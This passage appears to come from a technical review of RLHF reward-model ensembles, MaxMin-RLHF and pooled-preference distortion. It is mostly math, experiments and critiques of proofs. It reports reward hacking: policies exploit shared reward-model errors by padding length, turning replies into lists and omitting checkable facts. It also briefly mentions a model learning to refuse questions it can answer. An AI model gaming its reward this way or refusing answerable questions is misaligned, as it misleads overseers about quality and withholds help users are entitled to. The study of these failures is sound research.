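| Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Weakening the penalty lowered quality in every row, but least for the pretrain ensemble with a plain mean. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean helped the fine-tune ensemble a little and hurt the pretrain ensemble. Quality did not decline in this way for pretrain ensembles with larger members.

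T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it could have the same faults. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model without this training, to compare responses from the XL experiments. Its judgments also favored ensembles over single models, but they showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning than T5-XXL's had.

### Reward hacking that survived the ensembles

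Eisenstein and colleagues then tracked five features of the policy's output while they trained it against large-size pretrain ensembles, combined by the mean:

- Replies turned into lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, and about half of the policy's replies were after training.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
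- Reddit summaries copied more. The longest passage taken from the post also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter.
- News summaries left out numbers. A vague summary contains fewer claims that the article could contradict.

The lists are the most surprising result, because they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Nothing obvious in the comparisons trained the reward models to favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards these distant responses.

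They conclude that all members rated these features as improvements. The evidence is weakest for lists, because only three of the five members, when used alone, led the policy to use lists in about half of its replies. Taking the minimum of the members' scores might therefore have limited the use of lists, but the analysis covered only the mean.

Newer reward models have similar weaknesses. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality models still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models from several families on pairs of answers to legal and compliance questions. Each pair contained a sound answer and a rewrite of it, similar in length, with a planted flaw.

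For one type of fake or unsupported authority, six of the eight reward models scored the sound answer higher at least 83% of the time, while the other two did so only 34% and 44% of the time. An ensemble that includes some of those six therefore has members that usually score the flawed answer lower. For one type of broken reasoning, seven of the eight scored the sound answer higher only 46 to 69% of the time, so changing which models are in the ensemble would help less. These rates don't show whether the models failed on the same pairs of answers.

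### Disagreement is a weak guide to error

If disagreement between reward models tracked error well, developers could at least use it to find the responses that need checking. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether it does on summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. They fine-tuned every reward model in the ensemble from the same pretrained model, giving each a new random final layer and training it on a different random half of the comparisons.

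They trained an "oracle" reward model on the full dataset and used its predictions as the correct labels in the data for the ensembles. They could then measure how far an ensemble's predicted preference probabilities were from the oracle's and compare this error with the variance among the ensemble's members.

The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, so even the best ensemble's variance explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Giving members different data made no significant difference. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its variance was a poor guide to which predictions to distrust.

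Gleave and Irving also used disagreement between ensemble members to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on a random selection. They suspect the cause is the pretrained model that all the members share. Staying close to it lets a reward model learn from little data, but also keeps the members similar. Their evidence comes from one kind of task. They speculate that an ensemble with thousands of members might give usable uncertainty estimates.

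A small trial by Afrin and Shihab was also inconclusive. They trained language models with DPO on prompts chosen either for high disagreement or at random. Over three pairs of runs, choosing prompts for disagreement raised a separate judge's score by 0.023 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069.

### How many members an ensemble is worth

Correlation between the members' errors determines how much averaging can help. Suppose an ensemble has J members, each member's error eᵢ has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error has J terms for the members and J(J − 1) terms for the pairs:

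Var(ē) = (1/J²) × (Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²) = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/J. The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would give the same variance as the actual ensemble:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, five members count as 5/3, or 1.67, independent members, and ten count as 10/5.5, or 1.82. No number of members can count as more than 1/ρ.

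| Correlation ρ | 5 members | 10 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 |

The formula describes the mean, but correlation also makes the minimum less effective against overrating. The minimum overrates a response only when all five members do. This happens for one response in 32 if their errors are independent, but for one in six if the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5. At this correlation, each error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part of equal variance. All five errors are positive exactly when the shared part is larger than the negative of every individual part. The shared part and these five negatives are independent and identically distributed, so the shared part is the largest of the six one time in six.

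Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will have a low correlation. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. Panels of five were equivalent to 1.96 on average.

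All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and whether a minority answer to these is an error is debatable. But on RewardBench, where the judges picked the better of two responses, the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges.

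### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Suppose five reward models all give an answer 6 points. Its true quality may be 6, or it may be 3, with every model adding 3 points because the answer is a list. No calculation that uses only the scores can tell the two cases apart.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Write each score as rᵢ = q + eᵢ, where q is the true quality. For any function h of the prompt and response,

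rᵢ = (q + h) + (eᵢ − h)

The scores would therefore be the same if quality were higher by h and every member's error were lower by h. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how errors arise.

It helps to split each error into a shared part c and a private part uᵢ. If all these parts are independent and average zero, then

- variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
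- expected variance among the members = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula. Suppose one ensemble of five has Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, and another has Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1. The variance among the members is 0.08 in the first and 0.8 in the second, but the variance of the average error is 1.02 in the first and 0.2 in the second. The first ensemble is less reliable because its average error has about five times the variance, even though the variance among its members is a tenth as large.

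The minimum and the uncertainty-weighted score can't solve this problem. If every member makes the same additional error h, then

- minimum of (rᵢ + h) = minimum of rᵢ, plus h
- variance of (rᵢ + h) = variance of rᵢ

Both rules raise the response's combined score by h, just as the mean does. Suppose a good answer gets scores of 4.2, 4.0, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8. A worse answer deserves about a point less, and without the shared error it would get 3.2, 3.0, 2.9, 3.1 and 2.8. If the worse answer is a list and every member adds 2 points to lists, its lowest score becomes 4.8, against 3.8 for the good answer. The variance is 0.02 for both. Every rule therefore ranks the list higher, whatever the value of λ.

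Reward models can also share the error of scoring correct answers too low. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), the judges all doubt a certain kind of correct answer. The language model trained on their judgements learns to refuse questions that call for such an answer, even when it knows the answer, and using a jury of judges doesn't prevent this.

### How search finds the shared error

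Best-of-n sampling, here with K responses per prompt, favors responses whose scores are too high as well as responses that are good. Afrin and Shihab calculate how large the overestimation can become when the scores are averaged, assuming that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v.

For any positive number t, their assumption means that the average of exp(t × error) is at most exp(t²v/2). The exponential of the largest error can't exceed the sum of all K exponentials, so

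expected largest error ≤ (log K)/t + tv/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), which gives

expected overstatement of the chosen response ≤ √(2v log K)

This omits any constant offset for the prompt, which doesn't affect the choice. The expected quality loss relative to the best of the K responses is at most twice as large. If the errors are normally distributed, v is the variance of the average error, σ²/J_eff.

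With σ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and K = 32, the limit on overstatement is 2.63 points for one reward model, 2.04 for five and 1.95 for ten. Adding more reward models cannot bring it below 1.86. Going from 32 to 1,024 responses doubles log K, which multiplies each limit by 1.41. The limit for five reward models is then 2.88, higher than the limit for one reward model with 32 responses.

These are upper limits on the overstatement, not predictions of it. They also hold for a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if, given what the search has already found, the errors still average zero and stay within the same spread. Policy training can easily break this condition because it moves towards responses that the reward models overrate.

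Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles of reward models from the DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral families on answers from two small language models. They used a separate Llama-based reward model to measure quality. Four reward models from the three families counted as only about 1.5 independent ones. With 32 answers per prompt, going from one reward model to four reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The loss of quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. They tested only one group of four, so these differences may partly reflect which reward models it contained.

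Another test used school math problems, so a program could check the answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer. Taking the mean of five reward models' scores selected a correct answer for 12 problems, and taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement selected one for 13. The single reward model that had done best on other problems selected one for 9. These results are too close to show which rule is better. On average across all possible panels, five reward models selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

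### Varying the members

The most direct way to reduce shared errors is to build the ensemble from different pretrained models. Developers who can't afford several pretraining runs can use models from different families. Varying the preference data should help with errors that come from the annotators, such as a habit of rewarding length. The datasets need to be collected separately, with different annotators or instructions, because splitting one dataset leaves its biases in every part.

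Variety among an ensemble's members does not prove that their errors are independent. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average of ratings by four language models from different families. Accuracy on school math problems rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, as it did with a single evaluator. One of the four was the model being trained, which may have made the ensemble easier to exploit.

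### Measuring the correlation

A developer can estimate the effective number of members as follows:

1. Set aside prompts that play no part in training, and sample several responses to each. Include responses from the policy during training, not only from the reference policy.
2. Get an outside measure of each response's quality.
3. Calibrate the reward models' scores to that measure, and subtract the measured quality from each score to get the errors.
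4. For each prompt, subtract each member's average error. Then calculate the correlations between members and the effective number.

The result applies only to the kind of responses sampled. If the policy later learns a new way to exploit the reward models, an estimate from ordinary responses won't include it.

Reward models can also share a rare error even when their average correlation is low. Suppose five members have independent errors with variance 1, but all of them add 3 points to the 1% of responses that use some trick. The correlation is only about 0.08, and the ensemble counts as 3.8 independent members. Yet a sample of 100 responses contains the trick 63% of the time, and the 3-point bonus is almost seven times the typical size of the independent errors after averaging over the five members. If the responses are otherwise about equally good, one that uses the trick will usually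 get the highest score. Afrin and Shihab warn that correlations alone don't justify their bound, which also requires large errors to be rare enough.

### Using two outside measures of quality

Any measure of quality has errors of its own, and these distort the estimated correlation. Suppose the measure is q + η, where η is its error. Subtracting it from a member's score gives eᵢ − η. Every member's estimated error now contains the same −η, which looks like a shared error. If η is independent of the members' errors,

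Cov(eᵢ − η, eⱼ − η) = Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) + Var(η)

If five members have independent errors, each with variance 1, and η also has variance 1, the estimated correlation between their errors is 0.5. The ensemble then appears to be worth only 1.67 independent members, although it is actually worth five.

Afrin and Shihab correct this with a second measure. They calculate one member's error with the first measure and the other's with the second. If the two measures' errors, η₁ and η₂, are independent of each other and of the members' errors, they cancel:

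Cov(eᵢ − η₁, eⱼ − η₂) = Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

In a simulation where the average error had a true variance of 0.625, one noisy measure gave 1.63 and two gave 0.62.

The correction fails if the measures have the same biases as the ensemble. If a quality measure also overrates lists, subtracting it cancels the shared error, and the estimates miss it. In the extreme case, η equals the shared part c, only the private parts remain, and an ensemble worth 1.67 members appears to be worth five. The two measures should therefore work in different ways. A program that checks answers and a panel of experts are a better pair than two reward models trained on similar comparisons.

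Comparing reward models' scores directly is a useful first test. Afrin and Shihab found that the scores of reward models from the Llama and Mistral families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one of the models must therefore be a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts, but the comparison can't show which. Agreement would not have proved them right either, since they could share a bias.

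Precise guarantees also take a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used two measures to calculate a limit on overstatement without assuming normally distributed errors. With 80 pairs of math answers, the limit was too loose to be informative, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs.

An easier check is to track features of the policy's responses during training, such as length, lists and copying, as Eisenstein and colleagues did. A sharp change in one of these features shows that the policy is exploiting an error in the reward models, even if they agree with each other. However, developers can track only features that someone has thought of.

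After a developer corrects the errors found this way, a policy can still find new ones to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a reward model retrained on pairs of responses, one preferred and one containing a known exploit. When researchers trained a policy against the new model, the policy's score on a separate benchmark again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Most of the exploits differed from those found with the original reward model, so a developer would need to repeat the checks on new responses as training continues.

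## Training for the worst-off group with MaxMin-RLHF

Reducing errors in reward models doesn't settle a conflict between groups. Chakraborty and colleagues designed MaxMin-RLHF for this case. It has three steps:

1. Sort the annotators into groups according to the choices they made.
2. Train one reward model for each group.
3. Train a single policy, always working on the group whose expected reward is currently lowest.

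### What pooling costs a group

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons averages the groups' preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues measure how much two groups differ using the total variation distance between their preference probabilities. For a choice between two responses, this is the difference between the groups' chances of picking the first one. In the earlier 70/30 example, where the groups pick response A 90% and 10% of the time, the distance is 0.8. The pooled probability of 66% is 24 percentage points from the majority's preference and 56 from the minority's.

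The alignment gap measures what a group loses. Let F_u(π) be group u's expected reward under policy π minus the KL penalty, and let π_u be the policy that maximizes it. The gap is

gap_u(π) = F_u(π_u) − F_u(π)

Chakraborty and colleagues state this lower bound for the policy trained on the pooled reward:

gap_u ≥ (λ_ψ L_π / (16β²D²)) × Σ η_k × diversity(u, k)

- η_k is group k's share of the data, and diversity(u, k) is the distance between groups u and k.
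- D is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors. The theorem assumes that each reward is a linear function of these features.
- λ_ψ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix. It is zero if one feature is a combination of others, and the bound then guarantees nothing.
- β is the weight of the KL penalty.
- L_π equals 1/c, where c is the smallest probability that the policy gives to any response.

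According to the bound, a group loses more if it differs more from the others and if the others supply more of the data.

The formula doesn't match its proof. The proof shows that the gap is at least a multiple of the squared difference between the pooled reward and the group's reward. That difference is at least a multiple of the diversity, so the diversity should also be squared. One version of the appendix ends with a squared distance, but another squares only the constant in front of the distance. Because the distances are below 1, leaving out the square overstates the guarantee, so that a diversity of 0.1 contributes 0.1 instead of 0.01.

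The appendix also has L_π in the denominator, not the numerator, and this difference matters even more. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. L_π is then at least 10³⁰, so the guaranteed gap is practically zero.

With three or more groups, the sum over k can be wrong too. Suppose three equal groups pick A 50%, 90% and 10% of the time. The pooled probability is 50%, the same as the first group's, so that group's gap should be zero, but the formula gives a positive gap. One version of the proof avoids this by limiting the claim to a minority that differs sharply from the rest.

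The exact solution for the best policy leads to a simpler result that needs none of these constants. Solving it for the reward gives r_u = β log(π_u / π_ref) + β log Z_u. Putting this into F_u gives

F_u(π) = β log Z_u − β KL(π ‖ π_u)

The KL term is zero when π = π_u, so

gap_u(π) = β × KL(π ‖ π_u)

This holds for every policy, whatever its training method. For small differences, KL divergence grows with the square of the difference, which confirms that the bound should use the square of the diversity.

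The table shows the formula's results for the 70/30 example, with β = 1 and two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. For the maxmin policy, each group's two scores are assumed to average zero.

| Policy | Probability of A | Majority's gap | Minority's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the majority | 90% | 0 | 1.76 |
| Trained on the pooled reward | 66% | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| Maxmin | 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 |

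### What the theorem rules out

The obstacle in Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem is the single policy, although they call the theorem an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. A group's gap is zero only if the policy is the one that group would choose, so one policy can bring every gap to zero only if all the groups would choose the same policy.

Maxmin therefore leaves a gap as well. In the example, it reduces the minority's gap from 0.91 to 0.51 but more than doubles the majority's. No single policy can bring both below 0.51, because the two gaps add up to at least 1.02, a minimum reached at a probability of 50%. Only a separate policy for each group would remove both gaps.

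The maxmin policy is the best policy for some weighted sum of the groups' rewards, so a single reward can also produce it. In the example, equal weights are enough. Pooling is a problem because it makes the weights depend on who supplied the data. The theorem shows that this hurts a group with unusual preferences, but how to divide the unavoidable loss is still a question of fairness.

### Sorting annotators into groups

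Developers who know which group each annotator belongs to can train the reward models directly. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that this information is usually missing and infer the groups with expectation-maximization, a method that alternates between guessing the groups and fitting a model to each:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with one reward model for each.
2. For each annotator, calculate the probability that each reward model gives to every choice the annotator made, and multiply these probabilities together. Assign the annotator to the model with the highest product.
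3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons made by its annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results converge.

Suppose one reward model predicts that its annotators pick a simple answer over a technical one 80% of the time, and another predicts 20%. An annotator picks the simple answer in four of five comparisons. The first model gives these choices a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082, and the second gives them 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0013, so the annotator joins the first group.

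The method needs several comparisons from each annotator. In this example, even with perfectly accurate reward models, it would put 20% of annotators in the wrong group after one comparison, 5.8% after five and 1.2% after eleven. These errors affect small groups most. With 900 annotators in the majority, 100 in the minority and five comparisons each, the minority's group would contain about 52 majority members and 94 minority members. More than a third of the data for the minority's reward model would then come from majority members. With eleven comparisons each, the share would fall to about a tenth.

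Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that people cannot be sorted into groups if each supplies only one comparison and no group label. The likelihood formula in MaxMin-RLHF has this problem because it treats each comparison as a separate draw from the mixture of groups. The algorithm avoids it by multiplying the probabilities of all of each person's choices.

Developers must also choose the number of groups. If they choose too few, one reward model averages the preferences of people who disagree, which is the problem the method was meant to solve. If they choose too many, the algorithm may create a group of careless annotators. These annotators choose almost at random, so their reward model gives nearly the same score to every response. This group could stay at the bottom as training raises the other groups' rewards, and training would then focus on a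 reward that the policy can hardly change.

### The training loop

Each iteration of the main algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy, then makes one PPO update using that group's reward model and the usual KL penalty. Developers can estimate the expected rewards by sampling responses to a batch of prompts and averaging each reward model's scores.

Suppose group 1 assigns a reward of 1 to response A and 0 to response B, and group 2 does the reverse. If the policy gives A 70% of the time, group 2 has the lower expected reward, 0.3, so the next updates make B more likely. Once B passes 50%, group 1 becomes the worst-off and the updates reverse. After that, the policy moves back and forth around an even split. The share of updates that each group receives acts like its weight in a weighted sum.

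Constantly switching between groups can make training unstable. Wang and colleagues list instability among the practical drawbacks of MaxMin-RLHF, along with the computation needed to train several reward models and run reinforcement learning. PPO's critic may add to the instability because it has to predict a different group's reward after each switch.

The algorithm compares the groups' expected rewards directly, without first putting them on a common scale. If one reward model happens to score everything 5 points lower than the others, its group will probably remain the lowest throughout training, and the other groups will have no influence.

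Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate the method's fairness with a robot that delivers goods to two groups in different places on a grid of 16 cells. The example also shows how much the method depends on the scale of the rewards. The robot earns a fixed reward for reaching each group, and the two rewards can be very different. A policy that never visits one of the groups has a minimum reward of zero, so the maxmin policy visits both. But suppose the rewards are 10 and 1, and each visit to one group means one fewer to the other. The maxmin policy then equalizes the expected rewards by visiting the second group ten times for every visit to the first. This is fair if the rewards measure how much each group benefits, but arbitrary if they only reflect the units of two reward models.

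### The GPT-2 experiment

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with the film-review preferences described earlier. The majority, with 80% of the comparisons, preferred whichever of two texts a sentiment classifier rated more positive. The minority, with the other 20%, always preferred the shorter text. Both the reward model and the policy started from a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews.

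The policy trained on a single pooled reward wrote very positive texts that were longer than the minority wanted. The policy trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote texts that were both positive and short. Chakraborty and colleagues present these results in graphs, without exact figures.

This is an easy case for maxmin because a short, positive review satisfies both groups. An equal-weight sum of the two rewards might have produced the same behaviour, but the experiment compared maxmin only with the pooled reward and the original model.

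The failure of the pooled reward is also not straightforward to explain. If two texts are equally positive, the majority splits evenly and the minority picks the shorter one, so the pooled preference for the shorter text is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60%. A reward model that fits the data should therefore slightly favour brevity. It should favour the longer text only when that text is also more positive, because 80% of annotators then choose it. The pooled reward may fail because longer reviews have room for more praise and so get higher sentiment scores.

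### The Tulu2-7B experiments

The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 played the annotators, following a written instruction for each group. There were three pairs of groups, and their wishes conflict much more directly than those in the film-review test:

- P1: answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, or answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow.
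- P2: concise answers, or very informative ones that leave out no background.
- P3: friendly and humorous answers, or unfriendly ones.

Simulated annotators are probably easier to cluster than real people, because everyone in a simulated group follows the same instruction. Real people who prefer simple answers may still disagree about tone, length or politics.

To show how well a single reward model predicts a minority's preferences, Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of majority to minority data in P1. They measured accuracy as the share of a group's comparisons in which the reward model scored the chosen response higher. Accuracy for the minority was 70.4% when the groups supplied equal amounts of data and 42% when the majority supplied ten times as much. The second figure is worse than chance because the reward model has learned the majority's preferences, which are often the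 opposite of the minority's.

This result is direct evidence that the composition of the data determines which groups a pooled reward model serves. It also shows that a single reward model can predict the minority's choices reasonably well when the data are balanced. If the two groups had disagreed about every pair, 70.4% accuracy for one would have meant 29.6% for the other. The policy trained on balanced data did at least moderately well with both groups, so they probably agreed about many pairs, perhaps because both disliked wrong or off-topic answers.

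Chakraborty and colleagues report that MaxMin-RLHF improved win rates over conventional RLHF by more than 16% on average and by more than 33% for minority groups, without making the majority worse off. A win rate is the share of test prompts on which GPT-4, judging on behalf of a group, preferred the trained model's answer to a baseline answer.

The gain over a single reward model is smaller when that model is trained on equal amounts of data from both groups. The table shows the win rates for P1.

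| Training method | Group wanting simple answers | Group wanting expert answers |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward model, 1:1 data | 56.0% | 52.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF's win rate is 1.5 points higher for one group and 8 points higher for the other. It averages 58.75% against 54%, a relative improvement of about 9%. Much of the reported gain therefore seems to come from comparisons with reward models trained on skewed data.

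The skewed comparisons matter to developers whose data come mostly from one group. But once these developers have sorted the annotators into groups, they could instead give each group equal weight and train an ordinary reward model. That would take less compute than MaxMin-RLHF and, on P1, would provide part of the benefit.

### What about 50 prompts can show

The win rates come from 50 test prompts in a public set called Koala, and Chakraborty and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If each prompt gives an independent win or loss, the standard error of a win rate p over n prompts is

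√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.6 and n = 50, the standard error is 6.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 74%. A result of 60% is compatible with a model that does no better than the baseline answers.

The difference between two win rates is even less certain. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the 8-point difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 50) = 0.099

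The 95% interval for the difference then runs from −11 to 27 points, and the interval for the 1.5-point difference runs from about −18 to 21. An evaluation would need about 600 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point difference.

The models presumably answered the same prompts, which can make the comparison more precise because a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Even so, the result is weak evidence that MaxMin-RLHF is better. Win rates of 60% and 52% correspond to 30 and 26 wins out of 50. In the best case for MaxMin-RLHF, it won on all 26 prompts that the other model won on, plus four more. If the models were equally good, all four of those prompts would favor the same model one time in eight.

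The exact number of judgements is also unclear, because 57.5% of 50 is 28.75, and the total number of wins must be a whole number, or a multiple of 0.5 if a tie counts as half a win. A slightly different number of judgements would not change the conclusion.

Larger gains are easier to establish. A relative improvement of 33% could be a rise from 45% to 60%, which is 15 points. If the results are independent, a difference has to reach about 20 points to stand out from chance for one group, but only about 11 points for an average over three groups. The evidence that maxmin helps minorities more than a reward model trained on skewed data may therefore be sound, but the evidence that it beats balanced data on P1 is weak. These intervals also leave out variation between training runs, which could make the results even less certain.

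### Pooling can also fail the average user

Pooling neglects minorities, and Gölz and colleagues show that it may not serve people well on average either. Good average results might have led a utilitarian to accept the neglect.

In their model, each user values every response between 0 and 1, and picks response x over response y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))), where κ sets how consistently people choose. Gölz and colleagues call this constant β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. At κ = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

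The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. It is calculated for the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users can end up with half the average utility they could have had.

Some distortion is unavoidable because choices understate strong preferences. Suppose κ = 5 and 9.2% of users value response A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 90.8% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.04. The minority picks A 99.3% of the time, while the majority, whose preference is weak, rejects A only 55% of the time. A therefore wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response. A's average utility is 0.092, about 2.5 times the 0.036 of the others, but the pooled comparisons don't show this difference.

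If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

For ordinary RLHF without a KL limit, they prove that the distortion is never more than the square of this number.

| κ | Best guarantee for any method | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
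| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When κ is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about κ, twice the best possible guarantee. This is because a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by the share of their comparisons they win, a voting rule known as the Borda count. Without a KL limit, the policy always gives the response with the highest share. DPO has the same distortion in this model.

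A limit on KL divergence can make the distortion much worse, growing exponentially with κ. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three responses, a, b and c. Nearly all comparisons involve c, but the reference policy almost never produces it. Suppose κ = 10 and the two kinds of user value the responses as follows:

| Users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,999 in 5,000 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

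Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often, 0.025% of the time against 0.022% for a, because a few users love it. So the reward model scores b above a if direct comparisons between the two are rare enough. The KL limit keeps the policy from moving to c, so the policy picks b. The average utility is 0.0002 for b and 0.1 for a, about 500 times as much.

In this example, pooling favors one user in 5,000 at the expense of almost everyone else, which is the opposite of the problem that MaxMin-RLHF addresses. The example is extreme and depends on a large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference policy generates. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself. If the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unbounded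 even for a fixed κ.

Nash Learning from Human Feedback achieves the best guarantee in the table, with or without a KL limit. The method, which is unrelated to Nash welfare, looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the KL limit. Because the best policy for average utility is one of these opponents, the trained policy can't fall too far behind it.

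The other way to reduce distortion is to collect more comparisons from each person. With many choices from every user, developers could recover each user's utilities up to a constant and find the policy with the highest average utility. Sorting annotators into groups is a step in this direction, so a developer who wants to maximise average utility also has a reason to train separate reward models. MaxMin-RLHF both trains separate reward models and favours the worst-off group, so comparing it only with pooled reward models can't show which of the two produced the gains.

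## Worst-group training when the group is small or its data are noisy

MaxMin-RLHF trains a separate reward model for each group, so a group that supplies 1% of the comparisons gets a reward model trained on only that 1%. If that group is also the worst-off, most of the policy's updates depend on the least accurate reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. For small minorities, the policy scored far below one trained on the true rewards. The minority scored nearly as well as the majority only when it made up about 20% of the population.

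The absolute number of comparisons matters too. In the gold-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A group with 5% of the comparisons in a 20,000-comparison dataset has only 1,000 of them.

Each update also ignores every group except the lowest, even if the others lose far more than it gains.

### How noise lowers the minimum

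Suppose two groups have the same true expected reward v, and a developer estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them:

min(a, b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2

The average of the two estimates is correct on average. Their difference has a standard deviation of σ√2, and the expected size of a normal error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. So

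E[lower estimate] = v − ½ × σ√2 × √(2/π) = v − σ/√π ≈ v − 0.56σ

The lower of the two estimates falls short of the true value by 0.56 standard deviations (σ) on average, even though the two groups are equally well off. With five groups, the average shortfall is 1.16σ, the same as in a five-member ensemble. One badly measured group is enough to cause a shortfall. If the first group's estimate is exact and the second's has a standard error of σ, the average shortfall is 0.40σ.

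As with an ensemble, the shortfall matters because it is larger for policies whose responses the reward models score less accurately. Suppose policy A gives both groups 1 point, with errors of 0.1, and policy B gives both 1.3 points, with errors of 1. The lower of the two estimates averages 0.94 for A and 0.74 for B, so the minimum tends to favour A, although both groups would be better off with B.

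Noise also affects which group gets the updates. An error in one group's reward model can make that group look worst-off throughout training, just as a wrong zero point can. Sampling more responses doesn't correct this, because the error comes from having too few annotations. But once the policy learns to exploit the small group's reward model, the error raises that group's score without any real benefit to the group, and training moves on to another group.

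Identifying which group has the lowest average takes a lot of data when the averages are close. If each group's average comes from n independent measurements with standard deviation σ, a true difference of Δ between two groups equals two standard errors of the estimated difference when n = 8σ²/Δ², so halving the difference quadruples the data needed.

### Learning common features from all the groups

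Mukherjee and colleagues start from the fact that groups with conflicting tastes still agree on some things, such as wanting correct answers. Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, learns these common features from everyone's comparisons. The reward for group u is

r_u(x, y) = φ(x, y)ᵀ B w_u

Here φ is a list of d features from a language model, and the matrix B condenses them into K traits. All groups share B, but each group u has its own weights w_u for how much it values each trait. After fitting the reward models, the method trains the policy for the group with the lowest reward, as MaxMin-RLHF does.

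If d is 1,280 and K is 16, fitting a separate linear reward model means estimating 1,280 weights from the minority's comparisons. If the majority's data have already determined B, only 16 weights are left to estimate. The estimation error grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so it could be about one ninth as large.

Mukherjee and colleagues make the stronger claim that every group's error shrinks with the total number of comparisons, N, rather than with the group's own number. This can't be true in general, because it would mean that even a group that supplied no comparisons gets an accurate reward model, although the data contain no information about its weights. The proof goes wrong where it moves each group's error outside a sum over all groups, as if the error were the same for every group.

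*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar model in which each person has their own weights. Its margin of error has two main parts: error in the shared features, which shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, and error in each person's K weights, which shrinks only with that person's own comparisons. Sharing features therefore reduces the amount of its own data a small group needs, but the group still needs some.

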